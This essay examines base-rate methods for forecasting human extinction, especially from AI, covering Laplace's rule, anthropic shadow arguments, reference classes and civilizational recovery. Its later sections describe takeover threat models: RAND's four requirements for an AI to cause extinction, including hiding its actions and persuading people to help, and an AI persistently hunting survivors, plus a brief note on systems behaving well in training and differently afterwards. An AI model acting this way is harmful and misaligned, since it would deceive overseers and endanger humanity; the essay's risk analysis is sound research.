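Without a usable record, most of the estimate has to come from the prior. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that a poor prior does little harm in most of science because evidence soon outweighs it, but that evidence about extinction is so sparse that the prior matters much more. They discuss one attempt to get a prior from almost no evidence, the doomsday argument, which treats a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If humanity had a very long future, people alive today would be among the first few percent, and a random draw is unlikely to land there, so the argument concludes that a very long future is unlikely. Estimates from different versions range from less than a 2.5% chance of extinction in the next 5,100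 years to a 20% chance in the next century. Beard and colleagues rate the method very low for rigor.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) takes a more useful approach. It estimates when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Laplace's rule did badly here too, because it implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of 1956, when AI research began as a field.

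Davidson kept the structure of the rule but replaced the 50% chance in the first year with a figure that a forecaster chooses from comparable cases. The forecaster also chooses a starting date, a unit of time or effort, and how quickly the estimate should fall as the years go by without the event. With Davidson's preferred setting for the last of these, a first-year chance of 1 in *N* gives the following results after *n* years without the event:

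P(event next year) = 1/(*N* + *n*)

P(at least one event in the next *m* years) = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. To choose *N* for AGI, Davidson looked at several reference classes. Eleven major successes of science and engineering had taken a median of 75 years. Mathematicians had solved well-known open conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. Inventions that transformed work and society were rare enough to suggest a chance below 1 in 130. Davidson considered all these comparisons weak and settled on about 1 in 300, but thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. This gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% from Laplace's rule. Davidson meant these estimates as starting points and deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI researchers were to succeeding.

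When Davidson counted growth in the computing power used for AI instead of calendar years, the 4% estimate rose to 15%, because computing power was growing so fast that the next few years would contain many trials. One way to drop the assumption of a constant yearly chance, then, is to hold the chance constant per unit of whatever drives the event. Davidson also tried starting the count in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work. This gave about 0.2% regardless of the chance assumed for the first year, but Davidson called the result misleading because technology changes much faster now than in ancient times. The same objection applies to using 200,000 years of survival as evidence about AI.

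Davidson applied the method to the arrival of AGI, but the formula works just as well for extinction. The table counts from 1945 and shows the chance of extinction today implied by several first-year chances, chosen only for illustration.

| Chance of extinction in the first year | Yearly chance after 81 years of survival | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 83 | 47% |
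| 1 in 100 | 1 in 181 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,081 | 6.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,081 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,081 | 0.07% |

Survival since 1945 greatly lowers the risk estimate of someone who started out very worried and barely changes anyone else's. When the figure in the first column is 1 in 1,000 or lower, it almost entirely determines the figure in the last. Counting from 1956, the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1 in 20,000, and the AI experts' median of 3% to about 1 in 2,500. Both groups have seen the same decades pass without an extinction, and they can't use that record to determine which figure is better.

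A forecaster still needs a way to estimate the first-year chance. For nuclear war, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests using how often the two most powerful countries have gone to war with each other. For human extinction, a forecaster has to use evidence from other species, other technologies or lesser disasters, and these give very different numbers.

### The anthropic shadow

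The calculations so far have taken the record at face value, but any observer will find that their species has survived, whether the risk was high or low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes deadly catastrophes look rarer than they are. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the disasters that can't appear in an observer's past because they would have left no observer.

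Their main example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Picture 100 planets like the Earth. Fifty have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other fifty have one, and on five of them the inhabitants survive. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, and only five of those, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. In general, if *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of surviving it,

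P(catastrophe in the past, given survival) = *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The deadlier a type of event is, the more the historical record understates its risk. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They think the problem affects estimates for asteroids and supervolcanoes that rest mainly on traces found on Earth. It's smaller for exploding stars, because astronomers can count those in other galaxies, where an explosion wouldn't have killed us. They also criticize a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and the Moon with more energy than any collider for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. They reply that nobody would be here to make this argument if a collision had destroyed the Earth.

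Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this bias could undermine their ceilings. They added a step to their model, the point at which a species becomes able to study its own past, and calculated how likely the 200,000-year record would be given that humans had reached that step. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 87,000 ceiling rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 ceiling to about 1 in 12,000.

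If the risk of extinction had been very high, most of the few species that became observers would have evolved unusually fast. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the typical survivors would look back on only about 1,000 years of history. Humans look back on 200,000, which is hard to explain if the risk was high.

That reasoning fails if becoming an observer always takes a fixed time. If it takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that produces observers has survived at least that long, so the record adds no information to the adjusted calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it makes early observers impossible. They cite archaeological evidence that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, while such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing could vary by more than 100,000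 years within one species, it probably wasn't fixed.

### The case that there is no shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that the shadow is irrelevant to estimating risk. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth threatened by supervolcanoes, and Jill, who studies the Earth from a perfectly safe Mars. Jill could have found the Earth dead, so she can treat its survival over a great many generations as ordinary evidence, just as she could use a long run of coin flips to estimate how often a coin lands heads. Jack knows everything about the Earth's history that Jill knows, and all he can add is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So Jack should arrive at the same estimate as Jill, even though he couldn't have found the Earth dead himself.

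Thomas attributes the error in the planets example to base-rate neglect. Ćirković and colleagues looked only at planets that survived and left out what survival itself tells us about the chance of an eruption. Suppose a planet's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which the inhabitants survived. Compare a true chance of 50% per period with a true chance of 9%. Among planets that last all 11 periods, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 50%, and this effect is the shadow. But a planet is about 280 times as likely to last that long if the chance is 9%, because its probability of surviving is 39% rather than 0.14%. Taking both into account, the evidence favors 9% by about 72 to 1. Inhabitants who had never heard of the shadow would also have estimated 9%, since their record shows one eruption in 11 periods.

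Thomas makes the same correction to the 2019 models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans became observers, and then asked what the length of the record added. But humans had to survive long enough to become observers, and that survival is already evidence of a low risk. Once Thomas includes this evidence, the adjustment cancels out completely, and the original upper limits on the risk still hold, even in the model where observers always need 200,000 years to appear.

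The intuition behind the shadow is hard to shake. Inferring low risk from our survival seems like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes and concluding that the pond has no small fish. Thomas replies that it depends on what we can infer from the holes. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, big holes are good evidence that all the fish are big. Likewise, being alive after thousands of generations is good evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

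Thomas's argument depends on a contested premise, that people should simply match their beliefs to the physical chances they know about. Thomas accepts this premise but expects others to disagree. A fatal eruption changes how many people will ever live, and some theories of how to reason about one's own existence let that number affect how likely an eruption seems. If the premise holds, the arithmetic is hard to fault. An earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that estimating risk from past frequency is probably fine, though its author worried about having missed something because many smart people believed in the shadow.

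### What remains of the survival argument

The argument still holds for natural hazards. If Thomas is right, the shadow does not weaken it. Even if Thomas is wrong, the shadow weakens the ceilings by less than a factor of two, unless observers could hardly have appeared any earlier than they did. A forecaster can therefore treat natural extinction by 2100 as very unlikely and focus on other risks.

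Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about risks that began in 1945, whether or not the anthropic shadow applies. The method that gave Snyder-Beattie and colleagues a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year gives about 1 in 35 when the record is only 81 years long. Humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving those years at a yearly risk of 0.1% and a 44% chance at 1%, so its survival is only about twice as likely under the lower risk. If continued from now to 2100, the lower risk would add up to a 7% chance of extinction and the higher risk to 52%.

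It's not clear that humanity's survival so far is any evidence about the risk from AI. A year without extinction is evidence about that risk only if an AI capable of causing extinction existed that year. If such systems first arrive in the 2030s, our survival before then won't be evidence of how dangerous they are.

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, nearly 90 times their forecast for all natural causes together, so they don't treat AI as one more hazard that the long record covers. The skeptics in the 2023 study appealed to how long humans have survived. That history shows that humans are resilient to the hazards they have already faced, and it supports a low forecast for AI only to the extent that AI resembles those hazards.

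## Which past events should AI be compared with?

A forecaster who wants a base rate for extinction caused by AI first has to decide which past events count as similar. Depending on that choice, the estimated chance of extinction by 2100 ranges from less than 0.01% to about 30%.

### The reference class problem

Choosing which past events to compare AI with is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) explains that we can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change depending on which we choose. For example, a 19-year-old who drives ten miles a week has a high risk of crashing if classed with teenage drivers, but a low risk if classed with people who hardly drive. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for those who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues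 that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the view that a probability is someone's degree of belief. So a superforecaster can't avoid the problem by saying that 0.38% is a personal judgment.

The reference class problem is mostly manageable for car insurers because they make many predictions, so they can try different ways of grouping drivers and keep the one that best predicts claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Human extinction is an individual case. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that estimates of AI risk based on past observations are unreliable because there is no suitable reference class.

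Different methods can give very different rates for the same hazard, even when it has a decent historical record. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, looked at the chance of a solar storm as big as the one in 1859, the largest in modern records. Extrapolating from smaller storms gave 0.7% per decade. Reconstructions of older storms gave 6.4%, and Laplace's rule, applied to the time since 1859, gave about 11%, roughly 16 times the lowest estimate.

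For AI, the candidates are much less alike. The table shows five of them, with rates extended over the 74 years to 2100.

| Past events | What happened | Implied chance by 2100 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier technologies | None caused extinction | 0.1% if 1,000 technologies count, 1% if 100 do | Few of them could have killed everyone |
| Predictions of doom | No predicted extinction happened | No separate rate | Repeats the survival record |
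| Mass deaths | About 0.2% a year for events killing 10% of humanity | 14% for another such event | All were wars, famines or epidemics |
| Typical species extinctions | About one per species per million years | 0.007% | Averages over very different causes |
| Species that met humans | 34% of mammals died out | 0.08% counting years, 31% counting encounters | Only one newcomer |

### Earlier technologies and failed warnings

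People have invented thousands of technologies, and none has caused human extinction. If we apply Laplace's rule to technologies instead of years, 1,000 harmless ones imply a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next one causes extinction, while 100 imply a 1 in 102 chance. The estimate therefore depends on how we count technologies, such as whether the steam engine and the steam locomotive are one or two, and that choice shouldn't affect anyone's view of AI.

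Most of the list is also irrelevant. The zipper could never have killed everyone, so the fact that it didn't is no evidence about a technology that might. Suppose a forecaster counts only technologies that could plausibly kill a large share of humanity, and finds two, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Neither has caused extinction, so Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance that the next such technology will, and nearly all of that comes from the rule's prior. Narrowing the class makes the cases more like AI but leaves hardly any of them.

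Some skeptics use past predictions, rather than past technologies, as the comparison. A commenter in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, an online discussion about AI risk, argues that people have predicted harm from perhaps hundreds or thousands of technologies and that nearly all the claims turned out exaggerated or false. Another commenter, taw, put belief in a coming AI revolution in the class of beliefs in "a new world, be it good or evil", and gave that class a success rate of 0%. The Y2K scare, which a skeptic in the 2023 study brought up, would belong to a similar class.

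Every prediction of human extinction has failed because humanity is still here, so a forecaster who has already counted humanity's survival as evidence can't count the failed predictions as further evidence. The failed predictions do show that warnings are weak evidence. If people raise the alarm just as often about harmless technologies as about dangerous ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of one, and a forecaster should leave the odds of danger unchanged rather than lower them.

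### Mass deaths in human history

Events that killed a large share of humanity are a better-documented class. For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a script to collect death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labor. He then compared the tolls with the world population at the time. Technological disasters had killed too few people to matter.

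The result was 85 events, 17 of which had killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. These 17 were eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. The rate was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so events that killed 10% of humanity were about ten times as rare, at 0.2% a year, or one every five centuries.

Older disasters are probably missing from the data, so the true rate is probably higher than the recorded one. The recorded rate rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every kind of event, including famines, which better farming should have made less common. But the world has been much calmer since about 1960. Steinhardt thinks better food production has probably reduced famines for good, but is less confident that major wars will stay rare.

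We can compare this rate with the superforecasters' own numbers. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a risk of 0.2% a year gives

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁷⁸ ≈ 14%

*The Extinction Tournament* (Scott Alexander, 2023) reports that the XPT superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. That is about 0.12% a year, or 40% below the historical rate, even though their forecast also had to cover AI and engineered pathogens. Their forecast for natural pandemics was even further below the base rate. Alexander estimates that base rate at about 20% by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 4% and the experts 8%. He considers both forecasts reasonable.

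But the 14% and the 9% measure slightly different things. The XPT counted only events that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, while Steinhardt allowed a decade. Alexander isn't sure any event in recorded history meets the XPT's definition. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades. If no past event qualifies, the base rate is zero, and 9% looks high instead of low. The comparison therefore can't show that superforecasters were too optimistic, only that they weren't ignoring a much lower historical rate.

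For the hazards in the data, the pattern can't hold all the way to extinction. If events that kill 10% of humanity happen at a rate of 0.2% a year, the pattern implies that events that kill everyone happen at 0.02% a year, which adds up to about 1.5% by 2100. At that annual rate, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about four in a billion billion. The pattern must break down somewhere between 10% and 100%, probably because wars, famines and epidemics tend to end before they kill everyone. We can't tell from these events whether a catastrophe caused by AI would stop in the same way.

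### Using base rates to find what is new

Steinhardt uses base rates to identify which differences between the past and the present matter, rather than simply applying the historical rate to AI. He is responding to the common objection that technology has made the present too different from the past for base rates to be useful. He argues that being new can't raise a technology's risk much, since so many technologies have come and gone without causing a catastrophe on this scale. He thinks forecasters should look instead for technologies that share properties with the things that have caused one.

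The deadliest events could reach a large part of the world. Changes in climate affected a wide area from the start, pathogens spread by copying themselves, and armies could do damage far from home by coordinating large groups of people. AI systems can also copy themselves and adapt quickly to new data, and developers can train them to coordinate. These systems may also seek power. Few earlier technologies had any of these properties.

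Steinhardt therefore started from the historical rate, a 5% chance of an event killing 10% of humanity in the next 25 years, and added 10 percentage points for AI. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13% by 2100. Steinhardt also used base rates, but reached an AI estimate nearly five times as high for a period about a third as long. However, the 10 points come from Steinhardt's personal judgment of how much the shared properties matter, rather than from a count of past events.

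The base rate also depends on whether we count catastrophes per year or per doubling of the world economy. Steinhardt notes that the economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, they should have become much more frequent, and Steinhardt doubts that they have.

### Other species

Since humans have never gone extinct, some forecasters look at species that have. The fossil record suggests that a species has about a one-in-a-million chance of going extinct each year, or 0.007% over 74 years. During mass extinctions, the rate was roughly two to ten times as high, which still gives less than 0.1% over 74 years.

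These figures average over every cause of extinction, including many that don't threaten humans. We live on every continent, eat almost anything and number more than eight billion, so the rate for a typical species probably overstates our risk from the hazards it covers. It is very weak evidence about hazards it doesn't cover. For example, a base rate calculated from the dodo's history before the first ship arrived would have been very low, and would have left out the danger that ships brought.

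The concerned group in the 2023 study compared AI with that ship. Roughly 34% of mammal species died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread around the world, while Steinhardt puts the expected loss over such a period at about 4%. Large mammals suffered most. Losses were lightest in Africa, where mammals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defenses. Climate change was the main cause in much of Eurasia, but a review that Steinhardt relies on attributes almost all the losses in Australia and most of those in North America to humans.

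The forecast implied by the 34% figure depends heavily on whether the risk is counted per year or per species' meeting with humans. Spread evenly over 40,000 years, it is about 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.08% by 2100. Counted per meeting, it is 34%. The skeptics themselves gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and multiplying that by 34% gives 31%. The same fossil evidence can therefore support a forecast below the superforecasters' 0.38% or above the concerned group's 20%.

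Counting meetings makes more sense if the danger comes from the newcomer's arrival. However, it assumes that whatever happened to mammals over thousands of years would happen to humans within decades. It also treats the extinctions as thousands of independent trials, when all of them involved the same newcomer. A forecaster who wants to know how often a more intelligent species wipes out less intelligent ones has only one clear example of such a species, and can't tell whether intelligence was what mattered. Steinhardt found no data on this and lists it as an open question. Humans were also unusually efficient hunters with a varied diet. Most predators can't hunt their prey to extinction because their own numbers collapse when it becomes scarce, but humans could switch to other food.

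According to Rosenberg and colleagues, Blake, one of the skeptics, objected that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but would never bother to hunt down all the others, and that an AI might likewise not bother to hunt down every human. An XPT team had made a similar argument about raccoons.

The objection works against the scenario of an AI that sets out to exterminate people, but humans have seldom wiped out other species on purpose. The leading cause of extinctions today is habitat destruction, usually because people want the land for something else. Some species, such as cockroaches, do well in a world run by humans, while others, such as woolly mammoths, have died out. Teshi, on the concerned side, expected the goals of a much more capable AI to shape the planet much as human goals do now. On this view, whether the AI would try to kill us matters less than whether it would leave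 us somewhere to live.

The analogy also leaves out that people are building AI and can try to shape its goals, whereas mammoths had no influence on what humans wanted. One skeptic expected AI systems to pick up human values because developers train them on data produced by humans. This difference matters a lot if the training works, but the concerned participants doubted that it would. Stella, for example, argued that a system could imitate human behavior in training without having human-like motives, and then behave quite differently in a new situation.

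### Can there be an outside view of AI?

Forecasters have argued for two decades about whether any of these comparisons counts as an outside view. In 2005, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated Kahneman's story about the textbook on an email list. Yudkowsky argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that the outside view had worked there because the reference class was obvious, so an expert could recall what had happened to other teams doing nearly the same thing. No past situation is that similar to the arrival of advanced AI, and people who look for one usually have an answer in mind already, which affects the cases they find.

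Hanson replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that this standard was far too strict, because people nearly always believe their own case is unique, even when good comparisons are available. He suggested collecting predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and checking how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should use that class rather than predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson thought inside views are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement", much as simple statistical formulas often beat expert intuition.

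Yudkowsky's *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) is a dialogue about where comparisons with past cases stop working. Plato had argued that the dead must return to life because sleepers wake. In the dialogue, a critic asks why death should be like sleep and not like a candle that burns out. Both comparisons are outside views of a sort, and more comparisons won't decide between them. Yudkowsky takes it as a sign that no class will predict a new thing well when it's unclear which of several classes the thing belongs to, as it clearly is for AI.

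Hanson's own reference class doesn't favor the status quo. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes economic history as a series of abrupt jumps to faster growth. By Hanson's figures, farming societies doubled in size about every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. Extrapolating to another jump, Hanson gets an economy that doubles every week or two. Someone else could use the history of failed prophecies to predict that nothing much will happen. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky calls such disputes "reference class tennis" and adds a third class, the origin of life, to show how easily anyone can propose one.

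The experiments that gave the outside view its reputation involved much more ordinary tasks than forecasting AI. In one that Yudkowsky describes, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. When asked about earlier assignments, they correctly said that they usually finished one day before. Past essays are a good guide to the next one because they are so similar to it, but these results don't show that a forecaster should trust an analogy between AI and farming over an argument about how AI works.

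Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the real issue is how well grounded the concepts are. Yudkowsky's arguments relied on abstractions like "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to see how well people had done with such abstractions in the past. Yudkowsky's barrel test rules out confident numerical estimates from any of the classes in the table, including the newcomer species that the concerned group relied on. But Hanson's demand is fair, because failing to find a good outside view doesn't make anyone's inside view more accurate. Yudkowsky accepted part of Hanson's point and claimed only that reasoning about causes could support weak, vague predictions.

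Some of the confusion comes from the term "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo listed things people had called outside views in conversation, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, averaging several methods, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared both on this list and on a second list of things people had called inside views. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved an actual reference class, and worried that the rest gained credibility from the good reputation of reference classes. Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the term and name the method they are using.

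A critical reviewer of *Taboo "Outside View"* thought its advice to stop using the term was too absolute. The reviewer argued that people misuse plenty of useful words, and had often made better predictions by remembering to take an outside view. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask people what they mean by the term. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by his original advice. Another commenter saw a real difference between looking for patterns and reasoning about mechanisms.

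Superforecasters' rationales used several kinds of reasoning. When an XPT team cited the rarity of disasters that kill most of humanity, it was counting cases. When skeptics said that technology takes longer than people expect, they were correcting for a bias. Their distrust of long theoretical arguments was closer to a rule of thumb about strange ideas. Any of these may be sensible, but only counting cases is much like the methods that worked for textbooks and essays.

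### Mixing the classes

If no class is clearly right, a forecaster can use several. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) does this to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 0.01% to about 17%, depending on how the classes were interpreted and combined, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control were much higher, averaging 16% to 26%. This gap makes sense if the relevant cases include animals that survived under human control. Freitas Groff concludes that reference classes give some reason for concern without relying on speculation, but that most of them don't support a chance of extinction above 50%.

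The simplest way to mix classes is to give each one a weight, equal to the probability that it is the right guide, and add up the results:

P(extinction) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Take just two classes from the table, earlier technologies at 0.1% and newcomer species at 31%. The weights below are only for illustration.

| Weight on newcomer species | Overall chance of extinction | Share of it due to newcomer species |
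|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | None |
| 1% | 0.4% | 76% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 94% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 97% |
| 50% | 15.6% | More than 99% |

This supports Wesley's warning, in the 2023 study, against extremely confident starting points, because the class with the highest rate accounts for most of the total even when its weight is small. With a 5% weight on newcomer species, lowering the figure for earlier technologies from 0.1% to zero reduces the total only from 1.65% to 1.55%. Arguments about exactly how safe past technologies have been therefore barely affect the result.

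In this example, the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% corresponds to a weight of about 0.9% on newcomer species, and the AI experts' median of 3% to a weight of about 9%. Neither group necessarily reasoned this way, but the example shows that both could consider the comparison probably wrong and still give estimates that differ by a factor of about eight.

Other ways of mixing give lower answers. Samotsvety combines its members' forecasts using the geometric mean of their odds, which gives more influence to very low numbers. Its members put the chance that AI kills more than a million people in any one of the next ten years at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. This method gives about 10%, while a plain average gives 17%. With equal weights on the 0.1% and 31% above, it gives 2.1% instead of 15.6%. It's reasonable if the numbers are several noisy estimates of the same risk. If the forecaster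 instead thinks that one class is right but doesn't know which, the rules of probability require the plain weighted average.

Anyone can raise a plain average by adding another alarming reference class. The only protection is to give poor comparisons very small weights, which base rates can't supply. To decide whether AI has a 1% or a 10% chance of behaving like a newcomer species, a forecaster has to take the inside view and consider what goals AI systems will have, how much of the world they will control and whether people can stop them. Choosing 10% instead of 1% makes the forecast nearly ten times higher.

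## How much does the durability of civilization lower the risk?

A disaster that killed nine out of ten people would still leave about 800 million alive, more than lived on Earth in 1700. Many forecasters therefore think extinction is much less likely than catastrophe. History supports this view for disasters that strike once and then end, but offers much less support for it when the threat is a capable opponent that keeps going until nobody is left.

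### Recovery from past disasters

The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. Most governments and courts kept working, and the population had recovered after roughly two centuries. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, yet more people were alive in 1950 than in 1939. By the end of the 1960s, West Germany and Japan, whose cities had been in ruins in 1945, were among the world's largest economies.

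The recoveries from the Black Death and the Second World War both took place in a world that was mostly intact. After 1945, Europe and Japan could draw on American food, loans and markets. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020) that people hit by an ordinary disaster can expect help from outside, while survivors of a worldwide collapse couldn't. The losses were also much smaller than those that matter for extinction. The Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity, while the mildest case Rodriguez considers kills half.

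### Species, civilization and states

The "we" in "We always recover" can mean the human species, civilization or a particular state, and these are not equally durable. Four of the empires that fought in the First World War (the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman) were gone by the end of 1922. The Soviet Union, founded that December, lasted 69 years. Most of the people who lived under these governments outlived them. Humans have existed for some 200,000 years, but no state has lasted even 4,000.

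Rodriguez defined the collapse of civilization as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, transport and government, at the same time and for more than six months. She doubted that losing half the population would cause this everywhere, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed. Others thought a loss that large or smaller would probably cause a collapse, because modern industries depend on suppliers all over the world. History can't settle the disagreement, because although many individual societies have collapsed, and some never recovered, the whole world's systems have never failed together.

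Few people have studied the question. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for it and suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else.

The extinction forecasts in the XPT concern only the survival of the species, so a world of thousands of scattered farming villages with no cities or electricity would count as survival. The 2023 study also counted a collapse of civilization, but only if it lasted a million years, which is a very demanding requirement. Ten thousand survivors whose numbers grew by 0.1% a year would pass one million in about 4,600 years. For a collapse to last a million years, something would have to keep preventing recovery.

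So the short lives of states don't directly justify a higher extinction forecast, but they do weaken another of the skeptics' arguments, that people would notice the danger from AI and respond. That response would have to come largely from governments, which are much less durable than the species.

### From collapse to extinction

Rodriguez takes three catastrophes as given and asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation.

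| Killed at once | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure, more severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

These are her own judgments, and they don't mean that most survivors would be fine. If billions of people survived, she expects the food and other goods left in shops and warehouses to last only several months to a year, after which people would starve and fight. The same goods would last a much smaller population up to a decade or more, long enough for some people to learn to farm or fish.

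Survivors of a catastrophe might not know enough to stay alive. When the Franklin expedition was stranded in the Arctic in the nineteenth century, more than 100 well-equipped explorers died because they didn't know how to hunt there, even though the Inuit lived successfully in the same place. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and that others would have books. She checked a popular survival guide for the facts that people on several such expeditions had died from not knowing, and found nearly all of them.

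The population could also fall very far before it became too small to recover. Rodriguez estimates that a genetically healthy population needs at least 100 to 1,000 people, and even that isn't a hard limit. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left.

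Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If there are *k* groups, and each has the same independent chance *q* of dying out, then

P(all groups die out) = *q*ᵏ

Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has an independent 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, and with 8 groups of a million it is 92%, although it's hard to believe that a group of a million would have a 99% chance of dying out.

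This works only if the groups fail for separate reasons, such as a local drought or a contaminated well. If there is also a chance *c* of something that kills all of them together, the formula becomes

P(all groups die out) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ

If *c* is 5%, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, no matter how many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation underestimates this chance if the groups' fates are linked.

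She calls the work a first step, and several parts of it rest on only a few hours of research. It also leaves out a second catastrophe and any extinction that follows centuries of stagnation. But her conclusion for the first two cases doesn't depend on details, because extinction would require hundreds of millions of people to fail to survive almost everywhere at once. Her conclusion for the third case is much less secure. She worries, among other things, that small groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and so remain too small to last.

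### RAND's study of AI

In 2025, the research organization RAND studied whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

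They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. Ordinary climate change would too, because people could move to places that were still habitable. But they couldn't rule out extinction from engineered pandemics, where the main obstacle to killing everyone would be communities that cut themselves off, or from deliberate warming far more extreme than carbon dioxide would cause.

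Vermeer's overall verdict is that wiping out humanity would be immensely hard, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without humans, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society began to collapse

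An AI that lacked any of these would fail, but the team thought it plausible that someone could build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The study therefore suggests that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. It gives no probability, and Vermeer doubts that such numbers are much use to policymakers. Multiplying separate estimates for the four requirements would give too low a probability, because an AI able to run power stations and factories without people would already control many of the systems it needed.

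The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risk, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair criticism of any claim that RAND has shown extinction to be nearly impossible, since finding obstacles to three methods doesn't rule out others, but it isn't evidence that an easier method exists.

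### An opponent that adapts and persists

None of the disasters that humanity has recovered from was an attempt to kill everyone. A plague runs out of people to infect, and it can't plan a way into a village that has closed its gates. Armies usually stop when the other side surrenders. An AI that was trying to kill everyone could look for the places its first attempt had missed and try something else there. The fates of different groups of survivors would then be linked, because the same opponent would be working against all of them.

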